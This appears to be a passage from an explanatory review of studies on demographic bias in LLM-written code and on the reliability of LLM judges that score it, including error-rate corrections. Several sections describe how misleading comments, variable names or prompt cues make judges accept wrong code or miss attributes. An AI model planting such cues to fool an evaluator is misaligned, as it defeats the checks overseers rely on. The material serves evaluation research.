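The paper's abstract reports that protected attributes appeared, on average, in 87.7% of pipelines and 59.2% of conditional code, but the main text gives 88.3% and 58.7%. The paper also gives the number of models as nine in some places and ten in others, which may explain the difference. Both figures are averages over attributes, so they measure how often a snippet uses a given protected attribute. The share of pipelines that use any protected attribute must be at least as high.

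The pipelines had the higher rate in 178 of 200 combinations of model, dataset and attribute, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 165. Even the model with the lowest rate, Gemma 3 27B, used protected attributes 71.2% of the time in its pipelines, and CodeGemma 7B reached 98.6%.

A test limited to conditional code can therefore miss a model's use of demographic attributes. When Qwen2.5 Coder 32B wrote if-else rules to predict income, its use of race was not significantly above zero, but it used race 94% of the time in its pipelines for the same task.

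Small differences between models are less informative, because a model's rate can change with temperature. The main results use greedy decoding (temperature 0), in which a model always chooses its most probable next token. Gemma's rate for pipelines was 71.2% at temperature 0, 83.1% at 0.3 and 67.6% at 1.0. At every temperature, all three models tested used protected attributes more in pipelines than in conditional code, although Gemma's gap was under six points at the highest temperature.

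### Do models choose to keep race?

A model might include race because it copies every column on the list. The irrelevant attributes serve as a control for this, and the models left most of them out. Llama 3.3 70B kept 89.1% of the protected attributes but only 11.0% of the irrelevant ones.

Bui and colleagues conclude that including protected attributes is a "deliberate choice". The control rules out indiscriminate copying, but a simpler explanation fits the result as well as a preference for protected attributes does: the models kept any attribute with some predictive value. The prompt included the instruction to "only use useful attributes", and race may help to predict who repaid past loans, whereas a favourite colour won't.

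The published comparison covers only protected and irrelevant attributes. A comparison with the ordinary attributes would be more informative. If Llama kept about 90% of those as well, it treated race like any other predictor, but if it kept nearly all of them, it was already avoiding race to some extent.

An experiment with longer lists has the same gap in its evidence. The crime dataset has 95 ordinary attributes, and the researchers offered the models between 5 and 90 of them. With 5, Llama used protected attributes in 90% of its conditional code and 95% of its pipelines. With 90, the rate for conditional code fell to 20%, while the rate for pipelines was still 93%.

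The difference probably arises because each attribute in conditional code needs its own rule, with a threshold and a consequence, while a pipeline only needs the attribute's name added to a list. A model given 90 attributes therefore has to choose a few when it writes conditional code. Conditional code would then use a smaller share of all attributes, protected or not, so the lower rate needn't reflect greater caution about race. The reason makes little difference to someone who deploys the code, because real datasets often have dozens of columns and the pipelines kept the protected ones.

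### What instructions change

The researchers then added instructions to the prompts. A general one told the models to avoid biased code, and a specific one prohibited the use of protected attributes. They tried each with and without a request to think step by step. GPT-5 Mini took no part in these experiments. Averaging the results of the other nine models gives:

| Instruction | Conditional code | Pipelines |
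|---|---|---|
| General | 57.7% | 90.3% |
| General, step by step | 48.1% | 81.6% |
| Specific | 47.3% | 66.5% |
| Specific, step by step | 41.5% | 58.1% |

The general instruction had almost no effect. Even with the strongest version, pipelines used protected attributes 58.1% of the time on average, about the same rate as conditional code without any instruction. The rate was 40.4% for Qwen2.5 72B and 98.1% for DeepSeek Coder 33B. In one answer, Llama left out favourite colour and favourite prime number as irrelevant but trained the prediction model on race and on whether people were foreigners.

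Naming the columns worked much better. The researchers told four models not to use race, sex, age, foreign, foreigners, city or region:

| Model | No instruction | Attributes named |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 98.8% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.2% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.1% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.7% | 2.9% |

The three larger models can leave a column out when told which one. With the specific instruction, they seem to have trouble identifying which columns belong to the general category. The remedy therefore depends on the user already knowing which attributes are protected in the task, and such a user is also the most likely to notice race in a list of features.

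The complexity of the pipeline mattered less. Keeping the specific instruction, the researchers also asked for a short version, with only the code that loads the data, and a long version, with a search over settings and several evaluation metrics. The nine models averaged 63.3% on the short version and 70.0% on the long one, compared with 47.3% for conditional code. Most of the gap therefore appears as soon as a model chooses columns for a pipeline, before it writes any training code.

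### Is including an attribute already bias?

An if-else rule that deducts points for race treats people differently whenever it applies, but a pipeline that includes race might train a model that ignores it. In the network that Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari trained on the Adult data, race was an input but contributed very little directly to predictions. According to SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features, the average importance of race was 0.010, compared with 0.690 for age. Bui and colleagues would count a pipeline that produced this network as biased by race.

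They accept that such a model may not make biased predictions, so they speak only of a *risk*. They argue that the potential for discrimination exists once the model includes the attribute, and that fairness research advises against including it when the stakes are high. They make exceptions for purposes such as removing bias, but not for improving accuracy.

This is a good argument for warning the user whenever a pipeline includes a protected attribute. It doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that tests on conditional code "dramatically" underestimate bias. The 59.2% figure is based on rules that a language model has written, while the 87.7% figure is based on attributes that a prediction model may or may not rely on. Together they show that language models include protected attributes more often in pipelines than in conditional code, but not that the pipelines would treat more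 people unequally.

The evidence is mixed on whether removing a demographic attribute makes a model's results fairer, so including one may not be a reliable sign of harm. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested removal in four policy settings. Disparities shrank somewhat but did not disappear for school crowdfunding and student outcomes, and they did not change for housing safety. Models that predicted the mental health needs of inmates became slightly less fair on average without race.

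Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, measured the gap between groups in how often a model correctly identifies people who merit the good outcome. Dropping the protected attribute narrowed this gap by 2 to 9 percentage points in five of six datasets and widened it by 5 points in the sixth, on heart disease. They then simulated variants of the Adult data under different assumptions about cause and effect, such as whether gender influences occupation or the reverse. Dropping gender narrowed the gap by 13 points in one variant and widened it by 9 in another.

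On balance, these results favour leaving the attribute out by default, but they don't justify treating its presence as a measure of harm. Someone who objects to any use of race in lending, whatever its effect on gaps between groups, can still regard including it as wrong in itself. That objection is harder to extend to every attribute in the study. For instance, age is a common basis for insurance prices, but the average gives its use there the same weight as the use of race in a credit decision.

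Researchers could estimate how often including a demographic attribute leads to unequal treatment by testing a sample of the 3,500 pipelines. If they took 100 that use race and trained each with ten seeds, both with and without the race column, they would need 2,000 fits. At 77 seconds each, that is about 43 hours of computing.

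## Asking a language model which attributes influence the decision

Counting how often pipelines use protected attributes requires working out which columns reach the prediction model. Bui and colleagues used an LLM judge for this. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to read code and report whether it is biased, or through which attributes, though theirs only lists attributes.

### From a snippet to a score

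The method is the same for conditional code and pipelines:

1. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reads a snippet, reasons through it step by step and lists all the inputs that influence the prediction.
2. The researchers match this list against the protected attributes they have fixed in advance for the dataset.
3. Each match adds one to the count behind that attribute's CBS.

One example is the pipeline in which Llama 3.3 70B left out favourite colour but kept race. It predicts crime rates with a random forest trained on 12 columns, including median income, unemployment, `race` and `foreigners`. To be correct, the judge must list all 12. The protected attributes for this dataset are race and being foreign-born, so the pipeline counts once towards the score for each.

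The judge only has to list the attributes that influence the decision, not determine whether the code is fair or which attributes are protected. How it would rate the fairness of using age in insurance, for example, can't affect the score. Researchers can also match the same lists against a different set of protected attributes, such as one that includes education, without calling the judge again.

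The score still depends on which attributes the researchers list. Two of the 12 columns in the crime pipeline, `agePct12t21` and `agePct16t24`, measure how many residents are young, but age isn't on the list for that dataset. Proxies such as postcodes don't count either, as Bui and colleagues acknowledge. Matching can also fail if the code renames an attribute. If a pipeline converts sex into a column called `is_male` and the judge lists only the new column, a simple comparison of names won't find "sex".

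### What the method costs

The judge doesn't need the loan data, a working script or a trained prediction model. This matters because the main comparison covers 7,000 snippets (350 × 2 × 10), and the four experiments with added instructions cover another 25,200. Bui and colleagues ran everything on four H100 data-centre processors and report running times of one to two hours, depending on the size of the model. In the earlier illustration, fitting a small neural network once for each of 3,500 pipelines took about 75 hours.

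An LLM judge doesn't need a labelled training set, but people still have to label a sample to check its answers. At five minutes per snippet, the 126 snippets that Bui and colleagues used would take one person 10.5 hours to label, compared with 1,960 hours for the earlier classifier's labels.

Static analysis takes even less compute, and the column-tracing system Vamsa needs only a fraction of a second for an average script. Namaki, Floratou and colleagues (2020) tested it on 300 hand-labelled scripts, half from the data science site Kaggle and half from notebooks on GitHub. For the columns that a script explicitly selects as features, precision was 91.4% and 90.5% in the two groups, and recall was 92.9% and 94.1%.

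But Namaki and colleagues chose only scripts for which Vamsa could produce an answer. In the full collections, Vamsa identified columns in 80.9% of the Kaggle scripts and 74.5% of the notebooks. Some of the others used functions missing from its knowledge base. A language model's training data covers most common libraries, and the model can attempt an answer for any script. The two evaluations used different code, so they don't show which approach is more accurate.

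### The check against hand labels

Bui and colleagues compared five candidate judges on 126 snippets, 63 of them pipelines. The sample contains one snippet of each kind for every combination of nine models and seven datasets, and none from GPT-5 Mini. One author marked which attributes influenced each decision. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Judge | Correct, out of 126 | Accuracy |
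|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 124 | 98.41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 122 | 96.83% |
| Phi-4 | 120 | 95.24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 118 | 93.65% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 116 | 92.06% |

All five did well, but 126 snippets can't pin down an accuracy this high. The usual 95% interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), would run from 96.2% to an impossible 100.6%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such intervals are often too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

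(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 124/126, n = 126 and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval runs from 94.4% to 99.6%. It also did well in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges*, a newer comparison on samples of 15 to 100.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, for yes-or-no scores, Wilson intervals contained the true value 95.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for intervals made by resampling the data.

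Even this interval is a little optimistic, because Bui and colleagues chose Gemma for having the best score on the same 126 snippets. If all five judges had a true accuracy of 95.2%, their average here, and made independent errors, the best of them would still get at least 124 of the 126 right about a quarter of the time. A fresh sample labelled after Gemma was chosen would remove this problem.

There is also no separate accuracy figure for pipelines. If both of Gemma's errors were in pipelines, it got 61 of 63 right, which gives an interval from 89% to 99%.

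The CBS depends on decisions about single attributes, and the judge is probably more accurate on these than on whole snippets. The seven datasets have 20 protected attributes between them, so the sample contains 9 × 2 × 20 = 360 decisions about whether a snippet uses a particular attribute. If a snippet counted as correct only when the judge got all its protected attributes right, the two wrong snippets contain at most six wrong decisions, because no dataset has more than three protected attributes, and at least 98.3% of the decisions were right.

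A judge can have high accuracy and still have a high false-alarm rate, which is the share of unused attributes that it reports as used. Pipelines use most of the protected attributes, so only about 20 of the 180 pipeline decisions concern an unused one. Three false alarms among those 20 would make the rate 15%, but overall accuracy would still be above 99%. Bui and colleagues report neither recall nor a false-alarm rate.

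Longer code may be harder for a judge. The snippets in this study were mostly limited to 512 tokens. In *Schema Lineage Extraction at Scale*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 12 language models a similar question about 50 scripts in use at Microsoft, which averaged 1,989 tokens and mixed SQL, Python and C#. For each of 1,700 output columns, the model had to name the source columns and tables and reproduce the steps between them and the output. An answer with the wrong set of source columns scored zero, even if the rest was right. Scores were higher with larger models and more elaborate prompts, so accuracy measured on short snippets with one judge and one prompt may not hold for longer scripts.

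### How the judge's errors change a bias score

A judge's errors change the CBS in a predictable way. If t is the true share of snippets that use an attribute, r the judge's recall and a its false-alarm rate, then

reported CBS = r × t + a × (1 − t)

The first term counts the uses the judge finds, and the second counts its false alarms. With a recall of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a model that uses race in 20% of its snippets gets a score of 0.96 × 20% + 0.10 × 80% = 27.2%. A model that uses race in 60% gets 61.6%.

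Bui and colleagues argue that systematic errors would probably affect all conditions similarly and leave their comparisons intact. In this example they are right about the order, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 34.4. Subtracting one score from the other shows why:

reported gap = (r − a) × true gap

Here r − a is 0.86. If these error rates applied equally to pipelines and conditional code in the main results, the reported gap of 29.6 points between them would correspond to a larger true gap of 34.4 points.

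With known error rates, a researcher can also recover the true rate:

t = (reported CBS − a) / (r − a)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, with r and a estimated from a hand-labelled sample. The uncertainty in those estimates then has to go into the result. If the judge reads n snippets, and people have labelled m₁ that use the attribute and m₀ that don't, the approximate 95% margin is

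1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + t² × r(1 − r)/m₁) / (r − a)

where p is the reported CBS. For the model with a reported score of 61.6%, let n be 350 and both labelled groups contain 100 snippets. The corrected rate is 60%, plus or minus 7 points. With only 20 labelled snippets that don't use the attribute, the margin grows to 9 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the results to decide which kind needs more labels.

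False alarms matter most when the true rate is low, as with the trained classifier on CodeGen-350M's code. In an example from *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), 0.1% of content breaks a platform's rules, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. In the study of pipelines, the score for Qwen2.5 72B fell to 2.9% when the prompt named the columns to avoid. With a recall of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the true rate would be just under 1%, and about two thirds of the flags would be false.

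### When the errors differ between models or kinds of code

The argument for trusting comparisons fails if the judge makes more errors on one kind of code than the other. Suppose conditional code and pipelines both use race 60% of the time, and the judge has 99% recall on both. Its false-alarm rate is 1% on conditional code but 20% on pipelines, because it sometimes misses a line that drops the race column. The measured rates are then 59.8% and 67.4%, a gap of 7.6 points even though the true rates are equal.

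In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a severe case of unequal errors when LLM judges marked answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. For this judge, r − a was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points.

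A reversal like this is unlikely for the main results on pipelines, because listing the columns in a short script is much easier than marking biology answers. The judge reported that pipelines used protected attributes at a rate of 88.3%, compared with 58.7% for conditional code. If the true rate were 58.7% for both, the judge would have to wrongly flag 72% of the attributes that pipelines didn't use. If it were 88.3% for both, the judge would have to miss a third of the uses in conditional code. The hand-labelled sample would almost certainly have revealed that many errors.

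Smaller differences are less reliable. Gemma's gap between pipelines and conditional code at the highest temperature was 5.6 points, and a false-alarm rate about 15 points higher on pipelines could account for all of it. Rankings of models with similar scores are also doubtful, particularly since Gemma 3 27B judges its own code as well as the other models' code. The sample includes only seven snippets per model for each kind of code, too few to tell whether the judge is equally accurate on every model.

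Fiedler recommends estimating r − a separately for each model before comparing corrected scores. Separate estimates for the two kinds of code would be most useful for the main claim about pipelines, with extra labels for pipelines that load a protected attribute and then drop it.

### Protected attributes used to make a model fairer

A judge that lists influential attributes doesn't report why the code uses them. Here is an invented pipeline that uses race to give small groups more weight in training:

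```python
def train_reweighted_model(loans):
    X = loans[["income", "savings"]]
    group_size = loans["race"].map(loans["race"].value_counts())
    model = LogisticRegression()
    model.fit(X, loans["repaid"], sample_weight=1 / group_size)
    return model
```

The trained model never receives an applicant's race, so changing it in a counterfactual test would not change the prediction. But the race of past borrowers affects the model's weights and therefore every prediction. An LLM judge asked which attributes influence the prediction could reasonably include race, and the snippet would then count as biased.

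Bui and colleagues say that their method would flag such techniques. They give the example of adding a term to the training objective that penalises unfair results, which requires the protected attribute during training. *FairAgent* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to look for bias in a dataset, suggest ways to reduce it and tune a model for both accuracy and fairness. If many generated pipelines used such techniques, a high CBS could reflect attempts to reduce bias.

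Bui and colleagues read 180 pipelines by hand and found none that used a fairness technique, which makes this unlikely. Half came from the main experiment and half from the strongest instruction against using protected attributes, and each half had ten pipelines from each of nine models. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 90 extends to about 4%, so legitimate uses were at most rare in either setting.

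The result applies only to these prompts, though. The main prompt asked for useful attributes and didn't mention fairness. The stronger one prohibited protected attributes, which also rules out techniques that need them. In the skin cancer study, *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, what the agents did with skin tone depended on the instructions. Each agent wrote seven pipelines per instruction:

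| Instruction | AIDE | MLZero |
|---|---|---|
| Classify skin lesions | Didn't use skin tone | About half used it as a feature |
| Also be fair towards skin tone | Didn't use skin tone | Used it as a feature |
| Also minimise the performance gap | 3 of 7 measured the gap and tried to reduce it | Used it as a feature; 2 reported results by group |
| Also consider techniques such as reweighting | 7 of 7 applied a fairness technique | 2 of 7 reweighted by skin tone |

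Counting attributes could make AIDE look worse as its instructions became more specific about fairness, because AIDE started to use skin tone only when it tried to reduce the gap. MLZero used skin tone as an ordinary feature even without any mention of fairness. Asking the judge whether each attribute serves as a feature or only as part of a fairness technique could separate these two uses. The answers to this second question would need their own check against hand labels, and the 180 pipelines couldn't provide one because they contain no examples of legitimate use.

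### What the code alone can't settle

Some pipelines leave the choice of features to the data:

```python
X = loans.drop(columns=["repaid"])
selector = SelectKBest(k=5)
X_selected = selector.fit_transform(X, loans["repaid"])
model.fit(X_selected, loans["repaid"])
```

The selector in this snippet, `SelectKBest`, may keep race with one lender's data and drop it with another's. A judge would count race as used if it listed every column in the file, but not if it listed only the columns certain to reach the model. A person labelling the snippet faces the same ambiguity, so agreement between the person and the judge would show only that they resolved it in the same way. The code also never mentions race, so the judge would need a list of the file's columns to consider it.

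Vamsa failed on some scripts of this kind, which kept a column only if it had enough non-zero values. Namaki and colleagues point out that the general problem is undecidable, so no program can work out the features of every script without running it. A more capable judge would handle unusual code better, but it still couldn't infer the contents of a file it hasn't seen.

The method has no category for such cases, since an attribute either matches the list or doesn't. Allowing the judge to answer "depends on the data" would keep them out of both counts. A tester who has the data could then run those scripts up to the selection step and check which columns were chosen, usually without training the final model.

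## How reliably LLM judges find bias in code

The judge that Bui and colleagues used was 98% accurate, but it only had to list the attributes behind a decision. Other researchers have used language models to judge whether code is biased, what type of bias it contains or whether it is correct. Accuracy varies widely across these studies, and answers tend to be less reliable when the question leaves more for the model to decide.

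### Asking whether code is biased

In an early experiment, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to check for bias in functions that it had written and that their tests had already shown to be biased. It recognised only 18.84% of the functions biased by age, 12.50% of those biased by education, 29.27% by region and 39.47% by gender. The experiment included no unbiased functions, so these figures measure only recall, and the model would have scored 100% by calling every function biased.

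This fits the results of the repair experiments, in which GPT-3.5-turbo reduced the share of its functions biased by age from 23.35% to only 20.36% without test results, but to 5.39% with them.

Bui and colleagues asked nine models to answer yes or no to whether a piece of code used a protected attribute in its decision logic. The test set had 280 conditional snippets and 280 pipelines, and half of each were biased. One prompt stated only the rule for answering yes, a second added a definition of protected attributes, and a third also gave race, age and sex as examples. Average accuracy differed by less than 1.2 percentage points between conditional snippets and pipelines. They describe detection as fairly easy with the right prompt.

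Each model was probably given its own code to judge, as GPT-3.5-turbo had been. Bui and colleagues drew 20 biased snippets of each kind for every pair of model and dataset. Across seven datasets, that makes 140 of each kind per model, or 280 in total. They conclude that models recognise protected attributes equally well in both kinds of code but still put more of them into pipelines.

The test was easy, though, because every biased snippet used at least two protected attributes, so a model could miss one and still answer correctly. The unbiased snippets came from prompts that didn't offer any protected attributes, so words such as "race" and "sex" were unlikely to appear in them. A keyword search could have separated the two halves almost perfectly. An LLM judge is supposed to do better than a keyword search on code that, for example, loads race and then drops it before training, but none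 of the unbiased pipelines had to do this.

Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the harder task of judging whether the reasoning that models write before their code is biased. People checked 216 texts, 54 from each combination of biased or unbiased reasoning with biased or unbiased code. The researchers report an accuracy of 81.94% and an F1 of 84.71%.

These two figures also reveal what kind of errors it made. An accuracy of 81.94% means 39 errors, and if TP is the number of biased texts that GPT-5.1 flagged, then

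F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + 39)

The researchers used GPT-5.1's own labels to choose the 216 texts, half of which it had flagged as biased. With 39 errors, an F1 score of 84.71% requires 108 true positives, so people agreed with all 108 flags, and the errors were all biased texts that GPT-5.1 had missed. Its precision in the sample was therefore 100% and its recall was 73% (108 of 147).

GPT-5.1 therefore probably underestimated how much of the reasoning was biased. It flagged 74.3% of the reasoning in the medical tasks. If 39 of every 108 texts it passed in those tasks were also biased, the true share would be about 84%. The detector in ProbeDebias was trained on the same labels, so it may have learned to miss the same texts.

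### Naming the type of bias

Basha and colleagues asked an LLM judge to identify every type of bias in a code snippet, point to the lines responsible and explain the problem. The six types included demographic bias, where group membership changes the outcome, and proxy bias. Their main judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they compared its answers with their own labels for 784 snippets.

For demographic bias, Gemini's recall was 0.963 and its precision 0.720. The high recall is less impressive than it looks:

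- People found demographic bias in 409 snippets, and Gemini found about 394 of them.
- Gemini flagged about 394 / 0.720 = 547 snippets in total, so about 153 flags were false.
- The other 375 snippets had no demographic bias, so the false-alarm rate was 153 / 375, or about 41%.

The false alarms also affect the study's account of how common each type is. Basha and colleagues report that demographic, stereotype and proxy bias were more common in the full dataset of 7,840 snippets, which language models had labelled, than in the 784 that people had labelled. The middle column below is calculated from Gemini's precision and recall:

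| Type of bias | Hand labels, 784 snippets | Gemini's flags, same 784 | Model labels, all 7,840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 51.9% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Stereotype | 56.0% | 69.7% | 70.0% |
| Threshold or cutoff | 14.4% | 19.0% | 19.1% |
| Representational | 14.4% | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Proxy | 0.6% | 4.9% | 4.6% |

On the same 784 snippets, Gemini already reported nearly the rates found in the full dataset. The apparent increase therefore comes almost entirely from the judge. Correcting the 70% for demographic bias with the formula from the previous section gives

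(0.70 − 0.41) / (0.963 − 0.41) = 0.52

which is the rate that people found.

The false-alarm rate could be lower on ordinary code. The function names in these snippets already contain judgements about people, so a judge may flag even a snippet without demographic bias. However, the researchers adjusted their prompt using 600 of the 784 snippets, so the published precision and recall are probably somewhat better than they would be on new code.

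Gemini did worst on proxies. People found five cases, and Gemini found one of them and raised about 37 false alarms. Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate of recall, but the false alarms are still a problem. Basha and colleagues point out that occupation may stand in for socioeconomic status in one setting and not in another, and that the code alone may not show whether it does. A judge asked to look for proxies can therefore nearly always suggest one.

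Gemini's explanations were about 81% similar to the human ones on average, measured by comparing strings of characters. Some of that similarity comes from a fixed template used for one of the three parts of each explanation. Gemini's score for pointing to the right lines, about 91%, is better evidence that it based its answers on the code.

### Giving the reviewer a list of restricted attributes

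In May 2026, Rabbi and colleagues presented the Fairness Monitor Agent, which decides which attributes a task needs before anyone writes or reviews the code. It is a group of agents, each a language model with its own instructions, built around an ordinary code-writing agent:

1. An analyst turns the task into a requirements document.
2. A fairness analyst sorts the available attributes into required and restricted. Anything that the task description doesn't clearly call for is restricted.
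3. A developer writes the function from this document.
4. A functional reviewer looks for errors that have nothing to do with fairness, and a repairer fixes them.
5. A fairness reviewer reads the code without running it. It reports any condition that uses a restricted attribute and any required attribute that the code leaves out.
6. A fairness repairer rewrites the whole function, which then returns to step 4.

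The loop runs up to three times and stops early if the fairness reviewer finds nothing to report. The default in step 2 is deliberately strict. If the analyst wrongly restricts an attribute such as income, the function will probably fail to do its job, and a later review can catch that. But a function wrongly allowed to use religion may discriminate while otherwise working correctly.

Rabbi and colleagues tested the system on the 343 tasks of SocialBias-Bench, using GPT-3.5-turbo in every role and generating one function per task. They scored the functions with Solar's counterfactual tests and never showed the agents the results. This makes the score more trustworthy than the scores in the earlier repair experiments, where the same tests both guided the repairs and measured their success.

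| Stage | Biased by any attribute | Age | Employment status | Education | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's first version | 48.40% | 27.99% | 22.16% | 18.08% | 4.08% |
| After one round | 27.99% | 13.99% | 18.08% | 9.91% | 1.46% |
| After two rounds | 21.87% | 9.91% | 16.91% | 4.08% | 0.87% |
| After three rounds | 16.91% | 3.50% | 16.62% | 0.87% | 0.58% |

Three rounds of review and repair reduced the CBS by 65.1%, from 48.40% to 16.91%. The same model reached 8.77% after three rounds in the earlier experiment with Solar, where it received test results as feedback. But a system that only reads code can also work where nobody has written tests. This one needs about 15 calls to the language model for each function.

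The contribution of the sorting in step 2 is less clear. The developer's first version already uses it, and Rabbi and colleagues point out that its CBS of 48.40% is lower than the 60.29% for ordinary prompting at the same temperature. But the developer working alone in their software-team experiment had a CBS of 35.95% with the same model and temperature and no sorted list. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so only a run of the new system without step 2 could measure the effect of sorting.

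The paper also reports that functional correctness improved from 75.80% to 83.97%. This score is the share of attributes that a function handles correctly, meaning that it uses the relevant ones and leaves out the protected ones. Removing a protected attribute therefore raises the score, so part of the improvement is the reduction in bias counted a second time. The score doesn't measure whether the function uses relevant attributes sensibly, such as whether it sets a reasonable income threshold.

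Employment status accounts for nearly all the bias that remained. A function's output can change with employment status only if the function reads that attribute, so a simple name search would find it in every one of these functions. This rules out the explanation Rabbi and colleagues suggest at one point, that the bias is implicit because the models infer such conditions from world knowledge without referring to the attribute.

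Their other explanation is more convincing. Employment is closely related to income, so the reviewer tends to accept it as relevant for the same reason the developer used it. The fairness analyst may also have listed employment status as required for some tasks, in which case the reviewer had no reason to object. Either way, the model could see the attribute but misjudged whether the code should use it.

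Explicit lists also seem to work better than general instructions to be fair. In the software-team experiment, Rabbi and colleagues told the agents to "consider fairness to avoid social bias". The team's CBS rose from 24.49% to 30.93% when only the tester received this instruction, and to 31.06% when every agent did. With one function per task, increases of this size could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the instruction helped.

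### Comments, names and unused code

A judge may also react to things that have no effect on what the code does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked language models whether programs solved a given problem correctly. They took 200 problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution per problem, and removed all the comments. Then they made one irrelevant change at a time. These are GPT-4o's results for Python:

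| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| Comment that says the code is correct | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Comment that implies an expert author | 84.6% | 60.8% |
| Comment that implies a beginner | 79.6% | 71.0% |
| Comments that describe the wrong task | 60.5% | 82.5% |
| Random variable names | 87.3% | 55.4% |
| An added function that is never called | 77.7% | 67.2% |

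The expert label made little difference, but a comment that declared the code correct made GPT-4o accept nearly half of the incorrect programs. Comments that described the wrong task had the largest effect. In Java, they reduced the share of correct programs that GPT-4o accepted from 86.5% to 59.8%.

Most of these changes affected GPT-4o's overall acceptance rate more than its ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. Without any change, it accepted 84.7% of correct programs and 36.9% of incorrect ones, a gap of 47.8 points. With the wrong task description, it accepted 60.5% and 17.5%, a gap of 43 points. A similar shift in a bias judge would distort comparisons between code models. If one model often writes comments that call its code fair, and these make the judge flag bias less often, that model will get a lower CBS than another model whose code is the same apart from the comments.

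The wording of the judge's prompt can also affect its verdicts. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had models choose the better of two pieces of code, and added cues to the prompt without changing the code. A GPT-based judge chose correctly in 77.46% of test-generation cases without a cue and in 62.51% with distracting text in the prompt. Cues favouring one option raised accuracy when that option was right and lowered it when it was wrong.

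Both studies concern verdicts on correctness or preference, so their figures don't transfer directly to bias. A judge that lists attributes doesn't compare two candidates, so it can't favour the first one. Listing attributes is also easier than judging correctness. GPT-4o accepted more than a third of the incorrect programs even without any cue, and a judge that struggles to tell whether code is correct is more likely to rely on a comment. A comment should have less influence when the answer is a column name visible in the code.

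Some of the cues still have close counterparts in code that handles protected attributes. This invented pipeline has a false comment:

```python
# Race is removed before training.
features = ["income", "savings", "postcode", "race"]
model.fit(past_loans[features], past_loans["repaid"])
```

A judge that relies on the comment would wrongly omit race. Random variable names could hide what a column contains, just as the name `sx` did in the scholarship function. The judge could also list race when it has no influence, because a function uses it but is never called. The check by Bui and colleagues didn't vary any of these features, so its 98% accuracy doesn't show how accurate the judge would be on code that contains them.

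Moon and colleagues also tried having the judge write test cases before giving a verdict, but the judges remained vulnerable to the same cues. Huang and colleagues had already decided against using a language model to write their bias tests because such tests are often wrong and people would have to pick out the correct ones.

A simpler defence for a judge of bias is to strip out the comments first, since they can't affect what the code decides. That would remove four of the six cues that Moon and colleagues studied. Static analysis can often find the fifth, functions that are never called. The sixth, unclear variable names, is harder to fix because it may not be possible to recover their original meaning from the code.

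### Checking a judge again when something changes

More careful reading won't help a judge that shares the generator's assumptions. Using a different model as the judge might help, but models trained on similar text may also treat employment status as a fair basis for a decision. Having people decide which attributes are protected, as Bui and colleagues do, is safer because the judge then can't exempt an attribute that seems reasonable to use, though it can still misread the code.

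For conditional code, researchers can look for kinds of bias that the judge misses by running counterfactual tests on functions it marked as unbiased. The problem with employment status was found this way. The tests label the functions automatically, so a researcher can check thousands without reading them. Pipelines can't be labeled this way, so someone has to label a sample by hand.

An LLM judge's precision also depends on its prompt. Basha and colleagues revised their prompt four times, adding rules such as a requirement to quote the biased code. Gemini's overall precision rose from 66.32% to 85.69%, while its recall stayed above 95%. A study that switched prompts halfway through could therefore report less bias only because the judge raised fewer false alarms.

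A prompt tuned for one model may not suit another. With the final prompt, DeepSeek-R1 14B had a precision of 47.96% and a recall of 66.65%, and Phi-4 14B had a precision of 61.15% and a recall of 74.70%. Basha and colleagues based every revision of the prompt on Gemini's mistakes, so the comparison favours Gemini, though the other two models may simply be weaker judges.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that an LLM judge can give different verdicts when it evaluates the same case more than once. Basha and colleagues ran Gemini three times and found almost no variation in its overall scores, but individual verdicts can change between runs even when the totals are stable. Zhao and colleagues also found that one general-purpose Qwen model gave a usable verdict only about 44% of the time, compared with about 99% for a Qwen model specialised in code. If a script treats an unusable answer as an empty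 list of attributes, the code will look less biased than it is.

Changing the judge model changes the error rates, even if the prompt stays the same. If a provider updates or withdraws a model that it offers only as a service, later scores may not be comparable with earlier ones. Bui and colleagues reduce this risk by using greedy decoding and an open model, whose weights anyone can download and keep. A saved model will eventually fall behind newer judges, but its mistakes will stay the same throughout a study.

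Researchers who want to switch judges can run the new one on snippets that people have already labelled. The labels remain valid because the code hasn't changed, so people need to label the snippets only once. The set should include pipelines that load a protected attribute and drop it, columns with unclear names, and comments that misdescribe the code. It is also better to keep the set private, since Basha and colleagues warn that models may have seen published test data during training.

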